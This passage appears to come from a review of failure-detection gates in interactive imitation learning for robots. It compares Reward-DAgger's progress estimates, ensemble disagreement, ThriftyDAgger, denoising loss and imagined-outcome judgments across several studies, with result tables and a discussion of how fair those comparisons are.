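Reward-DAgger, the method of Li and colleagues, does not examine the learner at all. A pretrained vision-language model called Robometer-4B receives the camera images and a written description of the task, and estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the task is complete. The gate watches for two patterns in these estimates:

- **A drop.** Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that period. This might happen when the gripper loses an object.
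- **A plateau.** Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend, for example because the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The trend is a rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. The gate requires a correlation below −0.9 for a drop and below 0 for a plateau.

Engineers don't need to retrain or recalibrate this gate when the learner changes, but they do have to run a large model at every step in simulation and every fourth step on the real robots. Settings tuned on one task did not transfer reliably to others, but settings tuned on three usually worked on a fourth.

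Li and colleagues recorded 200 runs of a diffusion policy on each of four simulated household tasks. They used 50 runs to train the gates that needed training and tested every gate on the other 150. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on each task. ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, logpZO and two other detectors all had lower best scores on every task, but Li and colleagues plot these as curves and give no separate figures. LogpZO is the only one they describe as remaining competitive, at some settings with early alarms.

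This result does not isolate the effect of disagreement, because ThriftyDAgger also calls the expert when its risk estimate is high. The design may also have disadvantaged the ensemble, which came from the end of three rounds of interactive training and had learned from corrections that the monitored policy never received. If those corrections covered the states where the policy was failing, the members' predictions could agree there and give no warning. A fair test of disagreement would train the members on the same data as the policy they monitor.

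Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure whether an alarm came in time. Reward-DAgger needed an average of 12 to 18 seconds, out of a maximum of 40, to reach 0.95 in failing runs. The plateau rule cannot fire in the first 11 seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts to evidence of failure and does not anticipate it, which limits its use where mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo.

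On the real robots, Reward-DAgger's learner succeeded in 51 of 80 runs after two rounds, against 42 with ThriftyDAgger. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Li and colleagues also report the return on human effort:

success rate with the expert on call / (1 + share of runs with a takeover)

Averaged over all tasks and rounds, this measure was 0.63 for Reward-DAgger, 0.56 for Diff-DAgger and 0.52 for ThriftyDAgger. A gate that called the expert in every run, early enough for the expert to save it, would score 0.5, so ThriftyDAgger was barely more efficient than constant help. One weakness of the measure is that a gate that never called the expert could outscore one that did. Such a gate would score the learner's own success rate, which was 0.65 in the first round of block stacking, where ThriftyDAgger scored 0.61.

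### Judging imagined outcomes

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use a vision-language model to judge what the learner is about to do. Their system draws ten action sequences from a diffusion policy and predicts the result of each with a learned model of the environment. The vision-language model then describes these results and compares them with the user's instruction. The robot acts if one kind of result clearly fits, asks a question if several fit, and requests a takeover if none does. The system needs a few hundred recorded runs to train the environment model and 80 labeled scenes to calibrate the judgments.

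The study compared its system with an EnsembleDAgger gate that used disagreement alone, and with HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to intervene. The tasks were placing a cup in one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes, and placing a simulated nut on a peg with its handle to the left or right. The demonstrations included both options for each task. The table shows the average share of each run that required human intervention.

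| Task | EnsembleDAgger | HG-DAgger | Imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Block | 26% | 6% | 5% |
| Nut | 27% | 20% | 6% |

The last column counts each question to the user as one step. Yuan and colleagues argue that disagreement triggers needless calls when several different actions would all lead to good results. This is likely with these demonstrations, since ensemble members that commit to different bins would disagree even in familiar states.

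Each learner then trained on the same number of corrected runs and attempted 40 test runs per task. On the cup task, the original policy placed the cup where the user wanted it in 14 runs. Retraining raised this to 18 with EnsembleDAgger's corrections and 21 with HG-DAgger's. The system that used imagined outcomes reached 34, but it had already reached 30 before receiving any corrections, by choosing among sampled actions and asking questions. Retraining gained four runs with either EnsembleDAgger or the imagined outcomes, so the cup task provides no evidence that the new gate collected better data.

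On the nut task, retraining raised the total from 14 to 15 with EnsembleDAgger and from 23 to 27 with the imagined outcomes. The original policies did not take the instruction as input, so disagreement between copies of them could not indicate that the robot was heading for the wrong bin.

### Results side by side

The table shows the results for gates that use ensembles. In cells with two figures separated by a slash, the first is for learners that receive exact positions and the second is for learners that receive images. A dash marks a missing value.

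| Task | Policy type | Members | Metric | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (Khanal and colleagues) | Small network | – | Success after 20 demonstrations | 86% / 89% | 87% / 89% | Dropout 85% / 88% |
| Pushing a block (same study) | Diffusion | – | Same | 86% / 83% | 83% / 79% | Dropout 85% / 82%; denoising loss 94% / 89% |
| Lifting a cube (same study) | Diffusion | – | Same | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | Dropout 99% / 97%; denoising loss 99% / 100% |
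| Wiping (same study) | Diffusion | – | Same | 87% / 84% | 89% / 69% | Dropout 89% / 83%; denoising loss 90% / 89% |
| Opening a door (same study) | Diffusion | – | Same | 89% / 83% | 90% / 83% | Dropout 93% / 82%; denoising loss 93% / 84% |
| Driving (Cai and colleagues) | Small network | 5 | Success after 2,000 expert steps | 60% | 58% | AIM 82% |
| Four rooms (same study) | Small network | 5 | Success after at most 2,000 expert steps | 38% | 42% | AIM 63% |
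| Four simulated household tasks (Li and colleagues) | Diffusion | – | Best balanced accuracy in 150 runs per task | – | Below Reward-DAgger on every task | Reward-DAgger at least 0.96 |
| Four real tasks (same study) | Vision-language-action model | – | Success after two rounds | – | 53% | Reward-DAgger 64%; denoising loss 55% |
| Cup in a bin (Yuan and colleagues) | Diffusion | – | Success after retraining | 45% | – | Imagined outcomes 85% |
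| Nut on a peg (same study) | Diffusion | – | Success after retraining | 38% | – | Imagined outcomes 68% |

ThriftyDAgger's results are a poor test of disagreement alone because the method also uses a risk estimate. On the image-based wiping task, its learner succeeded in 69% of runs and EnsembleDAgger's in 84%, a gap of about three standard errors. Adding a risk estimate can evidently hurt, although it helped in Hoque and colleagues' ablations. EnsembleDAgger's results don't always isolate disagreement either, since Khanal and colleagues describe their version as combining the members' variance with the discrepancy from the expert's action.

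### How fair the comparisons are

In most of these studies, the researchers who proposed the rival signal also set up the ensemble. Khanal and colleagues' comparison of ensembles, dropout and the denoising loss is closer to neutral because all three were baselines, although their own method reuses Diff-DAgger's rule to mark where each failure begins. They don't state the baselines' thresholds or the ensemble's size, so readers can't judge whether these were well chosen.

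Li and colleagues tuned their own gate more extensively, searching 3,600 combinations of settings for Reward-DAgger but only 43 quantiles for each competing method. They chose settings on four fifths of the runs and tested them on the remaining fifth, so the larger search did not simply fit the test runs. But ThriftyDAgger had to use one quantile for both novelty and risk, and it might have performed better with separate values.

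EnsembleDAgger's threshold in Cai and colleagues' driving test was probably too low. The expert had control for 55% of all steps, so the learner had little chance to reach new states. ThriftyDAgger's expert had control for only 21%, and its learner did no better, which suggests that EnsembleDAgger would not have matched AIM with a higher threshold alone.

The studies also measure expert time differently. Cai et al. and Li et al. limit the number of expert actions, which is the most direct way to match expert time between methods. Khanal et al. count demonstrations, and Yuan et al. count corrected runs, so a gate that calls the expert earlier can collect more expert actions from the same number of demonstrations or runs. Some of the denoising loss's advantage over the ensemble could therefore come from longer demonstrations.

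Modern policies need a modified disagreement score, in which all ensemble members start from the same random noise. Neither Khanal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention this adjustment, so their results may underestimate what a well-adapted ensemble could do. The results are still relevant to an engineer who applies the original method unchanged to a diffusion policy.

### Where disagreement still competes

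Disagreement compares best with other takeover signals when the networks are small and the demonstrations show one main way to do the task. Extra ensemble members then add little computation, and low variance usually means that the training data determine the action. On the grid, every gate that Khanal and colleagues tested finished within about two percentage points of the ensemble. However, AIM's results show that disagreement is not always the best choice for a small network, particularly when the expert can supply labels for a learned predictor.

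For diffusion policies, the denoising loss is the better default on current evidence. It did at least as well as the ensemble in all eight of Khanal and colleagues' settings and requires only one policy. An ensemble is still worth considering for policies without a denoising loss, such as networks trained on squared error. Heo and colleagues' shelf experiments show that three separate policies can be used to collect useful corrections.

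The choice of signal depends as much on the type of failure as on the type of policy. Disagreement is suited to unfamiliar scenes and erratic actions, and it can trigger a takeover before anything has gone wrong. A progress estimate is better when a robot keeps repeating a failed grasp, because the ensemble members may agree on the action each time. If the expert changes her goal, the gate can detect the change only from her feedback, as in ConformalDAgger, or from an instruction that it can compare with the robot's plans.

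A robot that carries glasses, for example, might need both disagreement and a progress estimate. The robot may already have dropped a glass by the time estimated progress falls. Disagreement could prompt a takeover while the gripper still holds the glass, but only if at least one ensemble member proposes a different action from the others.
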